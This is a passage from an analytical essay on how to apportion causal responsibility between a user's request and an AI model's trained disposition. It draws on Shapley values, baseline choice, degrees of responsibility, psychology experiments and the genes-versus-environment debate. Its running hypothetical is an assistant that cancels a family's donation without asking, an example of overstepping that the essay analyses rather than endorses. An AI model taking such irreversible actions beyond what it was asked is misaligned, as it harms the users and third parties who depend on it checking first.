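Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley, which takes missing values from a second, specified input, the baseline. The value *v*(*S*) is then the model's prediction when the features in *S* have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The calculations for the donation have the same form. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies a somewhat longer list of axioms, but whoever applies it still has to supply the baseline.

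They see an advantage in this. An applicant refused a loan may want to know what to change, so the explainer can choose a baseline with the same age and other fixed features, and only the features the applicant can change will get credit. But this approach would lead the user and the developer to opposite conclusions. A family can change its message but can't retrain the model, so it would hold the model fixed, and the instruction would get all the credit for a rise of 0.74. A developer can't control what people type, so it would hold the request fixed, and the disposition would get all the credit for a rise of 0.70. Each result shows the party that asked for it what it could have done, but neither is a fair way to share a bill.

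*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) works through a case that closely matches the donation. A removal company's program recommends an applicant only if he is male and lifts well. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. For a man who lifts well, a method that draws missing features evenly from all possible values gives sex and lifting 0.375 each. A method that draws them from the actual applicants gives sex 0.05 and lifting 0.45. Sex gets less under the second method because nine in ten applicants are men, so being male rarely distinguishes him from the applicant he is compared with.

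Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the baseline to fit a specific question. Someone who asks why an automatic grader gave an essay a B+ probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so the explainer should compare it with the A− essays rather than all essays. They tried this with a model that scores loan applications by the risk of default. When they compared a rejected application with all others, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio seemed to contribute nothing, but when they compared it only with accepted applications, all three contributed.

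Kumar and colleagues object that an explanation relative to the average prediction covers why the result differs from the average, when there may be no possible case that produces the average. They also object that a Shapley value averages many comparisons, even after someone has chosen a sensible baseline. The instruction's 0.41 has this fault, since half of it comes from a comparison using a model the family didn't have.

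Recent work mostly accepts that there is no correct baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys 105 works, concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and proposes a ten-item checklist of what researchers should report. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, so the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the explanation. *Shapley in Context* (2026), a study of financial language, uses a baseline text to stand in for missing words, much as the household example uses another request.

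*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) compares several standard baselines, finds none more broadly applicable than the others, and looks for an optimal one. But a baseline can be optimal only by some criterion, and people with different questions may not accept the same one.

Testing how faithful explanations are to the model may not help us choose a baseline either, because explanations from different baselines might be equally faithful and still disagree. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that simulate physical processes, compares two baselines on two problems and finds no meaningful difference in faithfulness. It also warns in its guidelines that different baselines correspond to different questions and can produce unrelated explanations.

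### Can a principle choose the baseline?

One proposal is to treat every causal claim as a comparison. In *Contrastive Causation* (2005), the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argues that causation relates four things: a cause, an alternative to the cause, an effect and an alternative to the effect. On this view, "the instruction caused the cancellation" is incomplete. A complete claim would be that asking for a hard cut rather than a report caused the assistant to cancel the donation rather than leave it alone.

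On this view, the three comparisons don't contradict one another, because they answer different questions. This is also why the description of the action mattered so much. "Why did it cancel rather than ask?" points towards the training, while "why did it cancel rather than leave the budget alone?" points towards the user's message.

Contrastive causation makes the baseline explicit but leaves the choice of baseline to whoever asks the question. In a dispute, the developer will want to compare its model with careless rivals, and the user will want to compare the request with other users' requests. They might still agree on a comparison before they know the result, as people agree on a rule for sharing costs. Even then, a contrastive claim about the instruction describes only the difference the instruction made, and we would still need a way to divide an effect that also required the disposition.

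Another proposal compares what happened with what is normal. In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argue that people tend to consider alternatives in which something normal replaces something abnormal. Their theory draws on experiments about how people pick out causes and covers several kinds of norm: what usually happens, what people ought to do, and how a thing is supposed to work.

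Halpern and Hitchcock add this idea to structural models by ranking possible situations from more to less normal. An alternative situation can establish that something is a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. They grade each cause by the most normal situation that establishes it. Suppose that users normally ask for large savings and that assistants are supposed to check before they cancel anything. A situation in which the model checks first is then more normal than one in which the user asks for a report, so the disposition ranks as the better cause, though the ranking doesn't give either cause a share.

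We could also use the norms to choose the baselines and then calculate shares, but different norms give different rows of the first table. If most assistants on the market act without asking, a norm based on what usually happens makes the rival model the baseline, and the instruction's share is 85%. If we think assistants ought to ask, we should use the check-first model, which reduces the instruction's share to 53%, or to 10% if we also use the typical user's request. Choosing the second kind of norm means judging the model's conduct before we calculate the shares. That is fine if the question is about blame, but the shares then depend on a moral judgement as well as on causes.

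Norms are better at ruling out baselines than at picking one. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a driver who transports a bank's money. He could steal it, so in one sense he greatly influences the bank's revenue, but an economist would include him only if such thefts were reasonably likely. Similarly, an order to buy a yacht is too unlikely to be a useful baseline for the user's message. But a spending report and a request for moderate savings are both ordinary, so norms don't rule out either one.

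If no single baseline stands out, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over many. The method that Parafita and colleagues use also has a population built into it, since it starts from the average outcome when nobody intervenes. We can see the effect in the regular version of the donation example. As in the variance calculation, let *p* be the proportion of households that ask for a hard cut and *q* the proportion of assistants that act without asking. The Shapley values for the family's cancellation are then

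instruction: ½ (1 − *p*)(1 + *q*)

disposition: ½ (1 − *q*)(1 + *p*)

If 90% of households ask for a hard cut and 10% of assistants act without asking, the instruction gets 0.055 and the disposition gets 0.855, so the instruction's share is 6%. If we swap the two proportions, its share is 94%, although both factors were necessary in either case. The rarer factor gets the larger share, much as it did with the shares of variance, so we still have to decide whether the right population is this developer's customers, all users of assistants or something else.

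An average can also hide differences between the comparisons it combines. If half of the comparison households ask for a report and half ask for moderate savings, the instruction's part of the rise in the noisy version is about 32%, which matches neither group. Merrick and Taly found a more extreme example in a model that predicts bicycle rentals. The hour of the day was the largest factor in over 60% of the individual comparisons, but its average contribution was tiny because positive and negative contributions mostly cancelled out.

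We could report a range instead. Across the three comparisons, the instruction's share runs from 10% to 85%, so readers can see that 53% isn't reliable. But the range depends on which baselines we include. If we allow every possible request, we can compare the instruction with itself, and its share is 0. If we allow every possible model, we can compare the family's model with itself, and the instruction's share is 100%. If the baseline is an explicit order to cancel the donation, the instruction's contribution is negative, because the user's vaguer message made a cancellation less likely. A range is therefore informative only after people have agreed on a short list of baselines, and that choice raises the original problem again. Still, a user and a developer may find it easier to agree on three reasonable baselines than on one.

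### Do degrees of responsibility avoid the problem?

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility avoids some of these problems. The instruction's degree stays at 1 when we list three necessary stages of training, just as it did when we added the assistant's access to the account, so there is no need to restore it with the Owen value.

The degrees of responsibility also depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose the rival model always cancels the donation when the user asks for a hard cut and never does otherwise. Replacing the family's model with the rival would then change nothing, so the disposition's degree is 0 and the instruction's is 1. If instead the family's model always cancels when the user asks for moderate savings, and the check-first model never cancels, the instruction's degree is 0 and the disposition's is 1.

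The noisy version has the same pattern. The table gives each factor's probability of necessity, again assuming that neither factor ever prevents a cancellation.

| Compared with | Instruction was necessary | Disposition was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Report, check-first model | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Report, rival model | 92.5% | 25% |
| Moderate savings, check-first model | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Each column changes only when we change that factor's own baseline. Using the rival model as the baseline lowers the disposition's figure from 87.5% to 25% but leaves the instruction's at 92.5%, whereas it raised the instruction's Shapley share from 53% to 85%. The but-for figures are therefore easier to defend in a dispute. The user still has to say what they would otherwise have typed, and the developer how it would otherwise have trained the model, but neither figure depends on the other party's answer.

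The result still depends on how we describe the action. If we describe it as "changed something in the account without asking" and keep the original baselines, the instruction's figure falls from 92.5% to (0.95 − 0.45)/0.95, or about 53%.

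## How do people divide responsibility between joint causes?

People mostly don't treat responsibility as a fixed amount to share out. When experimenters ask them to rate each contributor separately, they can give high ratings to two people whose efforts were both necessary. But when they judge how much each of two necessary factors caused the result, they tend to rate the more unusual one higher.

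We can use experiments like these to find which measure comes closest to ordinary judgement, but not which measure is correct. If most people blamed the household assistant more than the user, the developer could expect complaints, and a lawyer could guess how a jury might react. But people's opinions would not change the probability that a different request would have saved the donation.

### Counting triangles

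Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, were the first to test Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility against people's judgements. Each of their 69 participants played ten rounds of a computer game with three simulated teammates. The players had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram, and the team won or lost depending on how far each count was from the right answer. After each round, participants rated every player's responsibility for the result, including their own, on separate sliders from 0 to 10, and the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total.

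Participants played under one of three rules. Under the first, the team lost if the players' errors added up to more than 6. Under the second, it lost if any player was off by more than 2. Under the third, it won if at least one player was exactly right.

Suppose that under the second rule John is off by 4, Toby by 3, Mark by 2 and Kathy by 1. The team loses, and a better count from John or Toby alone would not have changed that, so the but-for test gives nobody any responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives John and Toby 1/2 each, or 5 on the slider, and the others 0. A third option is to ignore the rules of the game and rate players by the size of their errors.

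The median correlation with participants' ratings was 0.61 for the degree of responsibility, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for the size of the errors. The degree of responsibility best fit the ratings of 52 participants, and the size of the errors best fit those of the other 17. But participants tended to blame a player more for a larger error even when the size made no difference to the result. Someone who judges the household assistant this way might blame it more for cancelling a large donation than a small one, even if it contributed equally to both cancellations.

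### Do the ratings rule out a fixed total?

In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) argue that people don't divide a fixed sum of responsibility. They describe one of their earlier experiments, in which a team wins only if players C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does. Participants blamed A more when only C succeeded than when only B did. Three players failed in each case, so participants can't simply have been splitting the blame equally among those who failed.

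However, Shapley values also add up to a fixed total, and they fit this result. The table shows A's share of the blame under three rules. The baseline for the Shapley value is a round in which everyone succeeds.

| Who succeeded | Equal split among those who failed | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Only C | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Only B | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |

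When everyone failed, participants blamed C more than A. This fits their Shapley values, 5/12 for C and 1/12 for A, but not their degrees of responsibility, which are both 1/3. The experiment therefore rules out equal splitting, but not every division of a fixed total.

The size of the ratings is better evidence against a fixed total of responsibility. In a later experiment, Lagnado and colleagues asked 40 people recruited online to rate player A's responsibility in various team games. In one winning team, where A and B were both necessary, A got a mean rating of 72 on a slider that presumably went up to 100. Participants didn't rate B, but a similar rating for B would bring the total to about 144.

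A's rating rose to 84 when success required A and at least one of three other players. A's degree of responsibility is 1 in both cases, but the Shapley value rises in such cases, as the instruction's value did when the model had two reasons not to ask. So people's ratings may follow the Shapley value in some comparisons without adding up to a fixed total.

### How important someone seemed beforehand

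The degree of responsibility does not match how responsible bystanders feel. If several people watch an attack and any one of them could have stopped it, each has a degree of 1 for the failure to help. But people feel less responsible in a group than when they are the only witness.

Lagnado and colleagues explain how people divide responsibility by distinguishing how pivotal a person was from how critical they were. A person is pivotal if acting differently would have changed the result, and the degree of responsibility measures how close they came to being pivotal. A person is critical to the extent that success seemed to depend on them beforehand. A simple rule gives a criticality of 1 to anyone whose success is necessary, and divides 1 equally among people who could replace one another. Its predictions correlated at 0.97 with participants' criticality ratings.

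For a team of two, the numbers are as follows.

| What happened | Criticality | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeeded, and the team needed both | 1 | 1 |
| Both succeeded, and one would have been enough | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both failed, and one success would have been enough | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both failed, and the team needed both to succeed | 1 | 1/2 |

The two measures agree when the players succeed but conflict when they fail. In games of this kind, participants held a failing player more responsible when the team had needed everyone to succeed. This is the opposite of what the degree of responsibility predicts.

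Ratings were still higher the closer A was to being pivotal. When Lagnado and colleagues kept the rules of the game the same, A's mean rating was 48 if two other results had to change before A became pivotal, 58 if only one did, and 82 and 90 in the two situations where A was already pivotal. Across all the situations in the experiment, the ratings correlated at 0.77 with the degree of responsibility, 0.67 with criticality, and 0.90 with a weighted combination of the two.

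Combining criticality with the plain but-for test worked almost as well, at 0.89, because the test and the degree of responsibility made nearly the same predictions in these situations. So the result supports adding criticality more than it supports Chockler and Halpern's exact formula.

If we count the cancelled donation as a failure, it resembles the third row of the table. Each factor was pivotal, but neither seemed critical beforehand, because the other could have kept the donation safe. People might therefore hold each factor less responsible than a degree of 1 suggests.

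The variant in which the user's order and the model's habit were each enough resembles the last row, because the donation was safe only if both were absent. People might hold each factor more responsible in this variant, although its degree of responsibility is only 1/2.

A family that was glad to save the money might instead see the cancellation as a success that needed both the instruction and the disposition, as in the first row, and give both high ratings. These are extrapolations from games in which teammates wanted the same result and did not give each other instructions, so they may not hold for a user and an assistant.

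### The more unusual cause

In the team games, a player's success and failure count as equally normal. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, studied how people judge joint causes when one is abnormal because it breaks a rule or is statistically unlikely.

In one story, Suzy and Billy walk into a room and set off a motion detector. Suzy is always supposed to be there, but in some versions Billy has been told to stay away. The versions also differ in whether the detector needs one person or two to go off. Each participant read one version of one of four stories and rated their agreement with a statement such as "Billy caused the motion detector to go off" from 1 to 7. A second experiment used unlikely events instead of broken rules.

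| Kind of norm | Causal structure | Mean rating, normal cause | Mean rating, abnormal cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Both needed | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Rule | Either enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Statistical | Both needed | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Statistical | Either enough | 4.67 | 3.89 |

People agreed more that the abnormal cause had caused the outcome when both causes were needed, and less when either was enough. The decrease appeared with both kinds of norm, although it was smaller than the increase when the norm was a rule. The first experiment kept data from 426 people. The second kept data from 370 of 480, because many participants failed comprehension questions about the story.

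How people rate one cause can also depend on whether the other is abnormal. Icard and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people saw Suzy as less of a cause if Billy broke a rule, even though her own action was the same either way. This happened only when the detector needed both people.

To explain these effects, Icard and colleagues suggest that people imagine alternatives, and imagine normal ones more often. If a cause is unusual, they mostly imagine it absent and ask whether the outcome would still have happened. If it is usual, they mostly imagine it present and ask whether it would have been enough under slightly different conditions. For a cause with normality *p*, from 0 to 1, this gives

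causal strength = (1 − *p*) × necessity + *p* × sufficiency

In the regular version of the donation example, the instruction's necessity is 1. Its sufficiency is *q*, the normality of the disposition, because the instruction leads to a cancellation only if the model acts without asking. The instruction's strength is therefore 1 − *p* + *pq*, and the disposition's is 1 − *q* + *pq*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking for a hard cut is normal (*p* = 0.9) and acting without asking is not (*q* = 0.1). The instruction's strength is then 0.19 and the disposition's is 0.99. Swapping the two values swaps the strengths. The strengths add up to 1.18, so they aren't shares of a whole.

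When either factor is enough on its own to produce the outcome, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so a factor's strength equals its normality. If the user's order is normal (0.9) and the model's habit is not (0.1), those values are also their causal strengths. A developer could therefore find that people treat the same overstepping as less of a cause when the user had also ordered the cancellation.

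The formula also implies that breaking a norm increases a party's causal strength more when the other party breaks one too. If the instruction's normality is 0.9, lowering the disposition's normality from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the disposition's strength only from 0.91 to 0.99. If the instruction's normality is 0.1, the same change raises it from 0.19 to 0.91. In a follow-up with 1,008 participants, Knobe and Icard report support for two further predictions of the model, including this one.

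### Is it really about blame?

If people blame Billy for breaking a rule, that could explain why they rate him higher as a cause when the detector needs two people, but not why they rate him lower when one is enough, since he broke the same rule in both cases. Icard and colleagues accept that blame may still affect some causal judgements.

Other evidence comes from cases in which nobody did anything wrong. Ozdemir and Walker (2025), in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?*, showed people a music box powered by spinning stars, some of which worked more reliably than others. Participants saw two stars produce or fail to produce music, then chose which one explained the result.

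In the first experiment, which had 51 adults, one of the two stars had always worked or never worked before. When the result needed both stars, 78% chose the abnormal star's behaviour, and when either was enough, 79% chose the normal star's. In the second experiment, which had 55 adults, one star had worked three times out of four and the other only once. This time 67% chose the abnormal star's behaviour when both were needed, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance, and 86% chose the normal star's when either was enough.

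Children aged five to seven almost always chose the normal cause in these two experiments, whatever the structure. In the first, two-thirds of them initially answered "both", and the experimenters had to press them to choose. Adults had to choose one cause from the start. A forced choice can show which cause people prefer, but not whether they think the other was any less necessary.

Ozdemir and Walker cite other theories based on imagined alternatives, including one by Quillien and Lucas. One version measures a factor's causal strength by how closely it correlates with the outcome across the situations people imagine. With the same normalities of 0.9 and 0.1, the correlation is 0.10 for the instruction and 0.94 for the disposition, the same order as under Icard and colleagues' formula.

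Squaring these correlations gives 1% and 89%, the shares of variance we calculated earlier for a population with those proportions. If people judge causes in roughly this way, their judgements may be a better guide to what to change across many households than to how to divide responsibility for a single action.

No theory fits every case. *Following the FAD* reports that people's judgements conflict with Halpern and Pearl's definition in several variations of one simple scenario, and also with two theories that add norms, including Halpern and Hitchcock's. The paper's proposed repair for the theories with norms draws on the view that ordinary causal judgements are partly about responsibility. So blame may still be needed to explain some cases, though it can't explain the music boxes.

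### Credit and blame when a person uses AI

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, studied how people judge someone who produces content with an AI system. They tested whether it matters if the AI has been personalized, meaning fine-tuned on work the user had previously produced without AI. Their preregistered experiment had 1,802 participants from the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore.

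Personalizing an AI seems to increase the credit its user receives. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* cites this effect for text and reports a similar one for paintings. In two studies with 774 participants in the United Kingdom, people saw identical paintings but read different accounts of how the artist had made them. They gave the artist more credit, and a stronger claim to authorship and commercial rights, when the AI was described as personalized to that artist than when it was described as a standard system.

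Personalization makes it harder to divide responsibility between the user and the training, because the user's own past work helped produce the model's disposition. If the household assistant had learned to cut costs from the family's earlier decisions, people might give the family more credit for a clever saving. But more credit for the family needn't mean less for the AI or its developer, and blame for a lost donation may not work like credit for a painting.

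Studies that don't involve AI give some reason to expect that people assign credit and blame differently. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) compares people who decide on an action (deciders) with people who carry it out (implementers). Participants blamed deciders for a bad outcome but didn't praise them for a good outcome of the same action. They didn't show this asymmetry towards implementers, which suggests that they judged implementers in less moral terms.

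The user decided only to cut spending, and the assistant chose to cancel the donation without asking. People who focus on the assistant's choice may treat the assistant, or the developer who trained it, as a decider alongside the user, even though the assistant at first seems only to be implementing the user's decision.

### Who would people hold responsible for the lost donation?

If people think assistants ought to ask before cancelling a donation, the experiments on norms suggest that they will see the assistant's disposition to cancel without asking as more of a cause than the user's ordinary request to save money. The assistant's overstepping should also make the request seem less of a cause. We should expect the opposite if the request was the unusual factor, perhaps because the user demanded savings that no reasonable household would want.

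Norms about what usually happens and what ought to happen could conflict here, since most AI assistants on the market might act without asking. Icard and colleagues describe a study of a similar conflict. A university department let administrative assistants, but not professors, take pens from a desk, yet the professors always took them and the assistants never did. When a professor and an administrative assistant each took a pen and none were left, participants mostly said that the professor had caused the problem. If people judge AI in the same way, a developer won't escape much criticism by pointing out that its competitors' models don't ask either.

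Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, review evidence that people prefer voluntary human actions to physical events as explanations. This may lead people who see the model as a mere mechanism to blame the user, who chose to send the message. Others may blame the developer, whose decision to train and release the model was also voluntary. People also attribute more causality and blame to intentional acts than to accidents, which would reduce the blame on a user who never meant to affect the charity.

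The order of events could matter too. Gerstenberg and Lagnado describe two people, Jones and Cooper, who win money if their coins match. Jones tosses heads, then Cooper tosses tails. Both results were necessary for the loss, but 92% of participants thought Jones would blame Cooper more than Cooper would blame Jones.

One explanation is that people credit each event according to how much it changed the probability of the outcome when it happened. Jones's toss left the chance of winning at 50%, and Cooper's reduced it to 0. In the noisy version of the donation example, this method would give the training 0.04 and the instruction 0.74, the same result as adding the disposition first in the Shapley calculation.

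But it isn't obvious which event people would consider last. The user's message came after the developer trained the model but before the assistant failed to ask. People may blame the message if they think about the training, or the assistant if they think about the moment when it should have asked.

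## Is there any fact about how much each necessary cause contributed?

There is probably no fact about how much the instruction and the disposition each contributed to the cancelled donation. An experimenter could find out what the assistant would have done with other requests and other models, but those results wouldn't show how much each cause contributed, and it is hard to see what else there would be to discover. Some other joint results do come in separate parts, so the answer depends on what we are trying to divide.

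Biologists have a long-running version of this dispute. They argue about genes and environment, which are both necessary for every human trait.

### Bricks and mortar

Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, compares two ways of building a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin finds it even more absurd to ask how many inches of a man's height came from his genes and how many from his environment. He argues that we can't assign quantities to causes that interact to produce a single event.

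The user and the developer are more like the man with the mortar and the man with the bricks. Cancelling the donation took both the instruction and the disposition, and neither produced a separate part of the result.

Lewontin contrasts this with asking which of two alternative causes produced an effect. Some people have a disorder because of one rare gene, others because of many minor genes combined with their environment, and researchers can at least try to tell these patients apart. Similarly, if the user's order and the model's habit were each enough to cancel the donation, we might be able to tell from the logs which one triggered the cancellation. Lewontin thinks the nature versus nurture debate began when people treated genes and environment as alternative causes in this sense.

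Since nobody could divide one person's height, statisticians divided the differences between people instead. Their method, the analysis of variance, starts by writing each person's deviation from the average as a sum:

deviation = effect of genotype + effect of environment + interaction + random variation

The effect of a genotype is the difference between the average for people who have it, across all their environments, and the overall average. The effect of an environment is defined the same way. Lewontin objects that this answers a different question from the original. The results also depend on which genotypes and environments are common, just as the shares of variance for the assistant depended on the population of households.

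Removing one source of variation can even increase the total variance. In the regular version of the donation example, suppose half of the households ask for a hard cut and half of the assistants act without asking. A quarter of the households lose their donation, so the variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the developer gives everyone the model that acts without asking, half of the households lose their donation and the variance rises to 0.25, even though the models no longer differ.

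Lewontin would rather study the norm of reaction, a table of the traits each genotype would produce in each environment. The four-row table in the first section is a small norm of reaction for the assistant. Researchers can't measure one for complex human traits because they can't put the same genotype through several environments, but a developer can copy a language model and run it on any number of requests.

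We have little reason to expect that better data would reveal the true shares for the assistant, even if one might hope for that with people. In the noisy version, we already have all four probabilities, and the rules for dividing the interaction still give different shares.

### When effects add up

Lewontin allows one exception, when the effects of genotype and environment add up. This happens if the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, and the difference between two environments is the same for every genotype. It then no longer matters which genotypes and environments are common. For the assistant, this would mean an interaction of 0.

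The exception can't help divide a single yes-or-no action between two contributors. The assistant either cancels the donation or doesn't, so the outcome is 1 or 0. For the effects to add up to 1 without interaction, one factor has to contribute all of it and the other none.

Frequencies can hide this. If we count causal types as we did for the original assistant, up to 370 of every 800 cancellations by the other assistant from the discussion of Shapley values could have needed both factors. Either factor alone would then have been enough in an equal number, and the two kinds of run would offset each other in the average. The assistant seems to fit Lewontin's exception only because its average interaction is 0.

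Amounts are easier to divide than yes-or-no actions. Suppose the user lists subscriptions worth $30 a month, which any model would cancel, and this model also cancels a $20 monthly donation whatever the user asks for. The household saves $50 a month, $30 from the user's list and $20 from the model's tendency to cancel the donation. Each cause produced a separate part of the total, so we don't need a convention to divide it.

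### Two forces and one plant

In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. We can answer this using classical physics from the particle's own situation, without knowing what is happening to any other particle. One law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and we add the two.

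If a division of an outcome among its causes depends on other cases that had no effect on that outcome, it describes a population rather than the one case. The analysis of variance does this. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, points out that the method divides up one plant's height using the heights of all the plants in a table, although the other plants had no effect on it.

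The same thing happens if we use the method to divide one household's cancellation. The shares change when other households change, even if nothing changes in this one. When half of the households ask for a hard cut and half of the assistants act without asking, a household that loses its donation is 0.75 above the average. The instruction, the disposition and the interaction each account for 0.25. If 90% of households ask for a hard cut and 10% of assistants act without asking, the same household is 0.91 above the average. The instruction then accounts for 0.01, the disposition for 0.81 and the interaction for 0.09.

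Sober concludes that causation can be local even if its magnitude isn't, and that different sciences understand the apportioning of causal responsibility differently. Even in physics, we can't always divide an effect between its causes. The two forces add up to the acceleration, but if the particle hits a detector only because both forces pushed it, the hit has the same structure as the cancelled donation, and knowing the forces doesn't tell us how to divide it.

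To pass Sober's test, a language model would need to contain something like two separate forces, and these are hard to find. The model turns the user's message into numbers using a table of values learned in training, then combines those numbers with other trained values. Apart from some constants that are the same for every message, nearly every number in the calculation depends on both the message and the training.

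Suppose one step multiplies a 3, which depends on the message, by a trained value of 4. The result is 12, and there is no obvious answer to how much of it came from the 3. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which gives one way to divide the result, but the shares depend on the unit of measurement, much as Shapley values depend on the baseline. Since log 12 = log 3 + log 4, the 3 gets a share of 44%. If the 3 and 4 are the sides of a rectangle in metres, the same sides measure 300 and 400 in centimetres, and the shorter side's share becomes 49%.

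### Northcott's alternative

Northcott agrees that the analysis of variance is a poor measure of causes, but he thinks there is a better one that works in both physics and biology. The efficacy of a cause is the difference it makes compared with a stated alternative, with the other conditions held as constant as possible:

efficacy = effect with the cause − effect with the alternative

He illustrates the advantage with a farmer who has an old greenhouse and an old strain of plant, and can afford to replace only one of them. The table gives the yield per plant.

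| | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Old strain | 4 | 6 |
| New strain | 8 | 2 |

The new strain would raise the yield by 4 and the new greenhouse would raise it by 2, so the farmer should buy the new strain. But both strains have an average yield of 5 across the two greenhouses, so an analysis of variance gives the strain no main effect and ranks the greenhouse as the more important cause. This result depends on the yield of the new strain in the new greenhouse (the bottom right-hand cell), and the farmer can't afford both.

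A developer could make a similar mistake with the assistant by relying on averages that include households with other models and other messages, and may then choose the wrong change. To find out how to protect a household that has this model and sends this message, the developer should start from that case and change one thing at a time.

In another of Northcott's examples, a corn plant is 145 cm tall. It would not have grown at all without its genes, or without its environment, so each has an efficacy of 145 cm. Northcott sees no paradox, because the two together also have an efficacy of 145 cm. In the noisy version of the donation example, the instruction has an efficacy of 0.74 and the disposition 0.70, while the two together have 0.78. These are the but-for effects from the first section, and Northcott doesn't require them to add up.

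Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, challenges the common view that we can't apportion responsibility for one organism's trait. He thinks this view comes from comparing each factor with its complete absence. His example is a genetically modified plant that grows to 85 units with expensive fertilizer. Compared with a normal breed, its genes are responsible for 5 of those units. Compared with average fertilizer, the expensive fertilizer is responsible for 30. Many such comparisons are possible and none is the correct one, but Northcott thinks this is true of causes in general.

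Northcott is right that there are quantitative facts about a single plant. They work as shares here only because he assumed, for simplicity, that the breed and the fertilizer don't interact. A normal plant with average fertilizer grows to 50 units, and 50 + 5 + 30 = 85. For the assistant, the corresponding sum is 0.02 + 0.74 + 0.70 = 1.46, which is too high to be a probability. So Northcott gives us a good measure of how much difference the instruction made to this cancellation, but no way to divide the cancellation among its causes.

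### A function and its argument

In mathematical terms, training fixes a function, a rule that assigns an output to every input. The user supplies the argument, the particular input to which the model applies the function. (For a model with random draws, we can treat the draws as part of the argument.)

We can give all the credit to either training or the user, depending on which factor we treat as given. If we take the message as given, the output depends entirely on training, which had already settled what the assistant would do with this message and every other one. If we take the trained function as given, the output depends entirely on the user's message. In the regular version, *C* = *I* × *D* becomes *C* = *D* if we fix *I* at 1, and *C* = *I* if we fix *D* at 1. Neither argument gives us a reason to choose which factor to fix.

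The function also affects every other household that uses the model. That is a good reason for the developer to take more care, but it doesn't increase the developer's contribution to this cancellation.

Oftedal (2005, *Heritability and Genetic Causation*) uses a distinction between structuring and triggering causes to explain why Lewontin and the philosopher Neven Sesardic disagree about whether heritability measures genetic causation. A structuring cause sets up a system so that a certain trigger will have a certain effect, and a triggering cause sets off that effect. An electrician's wiring explains why pressing a button rings the doorbell, while a visitor's finger explains why it rang at noon. Similarly, training explains why a request for savings can lead this assistant to cancel a donation, and the user's message explains why it did so on that day. Each explanation fully answers a different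 question, so it isn't clear what it would mean to say that one of the causes contributed 53%.

Talking about functions also shows that "the training" has little to do with a disposition in any one case. Suppose the developer had changed only the model's output for this exact message. The model would not have cancelled the donation, but it would still have been disposed to act without asking in nearly every other situation. The cancellation therefore depended on training only for that one output. We call the output the result of a disposition because the model behaves similarly elsewhere, which is a fact about many possible actions.

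### When the two factors aren't separate

All the calculations so far assume that we can change the message without changing the disposition. Marks, Lindsey and Olah's persona selection model gives a reason to doubt this. If training refines one character but the user's message can bring out another, the message helps determine which disposition is active.

Suppose the model plays a character that acts without asking whenever it receives a blunt demand for savings, and otherwise plays one that checks first. If we replace the demand with a request for a report, the character changes too. Using the same invented probabilities as before, the chance of a cancellation then falls from 0.80 to 0.02, instead of to 0.06. The whole rise of 0.78 now depends on the message, but it also depends on the training, which produced both characters and the tendency to switch between them.

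We could treat the switching as part of the trained disposition, since a blunt message can be one of the conditions that trigger it. This makes the disposition independent of the message again, but only because *D* now covers how the model responds to both kinds of message. We are then back to dividing an output between a function and its argument.

Genes and environment can be hard to separate for similar reasons. Lewontin mentions that an animal with a heat-sensitive genotype may look for cooler habitats. He also describes how genes that affect skin colour can lead to discrimination in hiring and so lower a person's income. This effect would appear in an analysis of variance as heritability of economic success, although the discrimination is part of the person's environment.

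Personalization creates another link between the user and the model. Suppose the developer trained the household assistant to imitate the family's past decisions, and it acts without asking because the family had always approved quick cuts. The disposition then needs both the family's history, *H*, and the developer's method of imitating it, *M*:

*C* = *I* × *H* × *M*

All three factors were necessary, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The user gets 2/3 if we count the history (*H*) as part of the user's contribution, and 1/3 if we count it as part of the training. If we treat the family and the developer as one player each, each gets 1/2. An experiment can show what happens without *H*, but not whether *H* belongs to the user or to the training, because it belongs to both.

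The family may also have changed its mind since then. Perhaps it approved those cuts when money was short, and would now want the assistant to ask. The model would still be acting on the user's preference, but an old one. To measure the effect of the family's preferences, we would have to decide whether to change only what the family wants today or also the earlier wishes that shaped the model. Changing the wishes behind both the history and the message would alter *H* and *I* together, so we couldn't hold the model fixed.

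### Does causation come in degrees?

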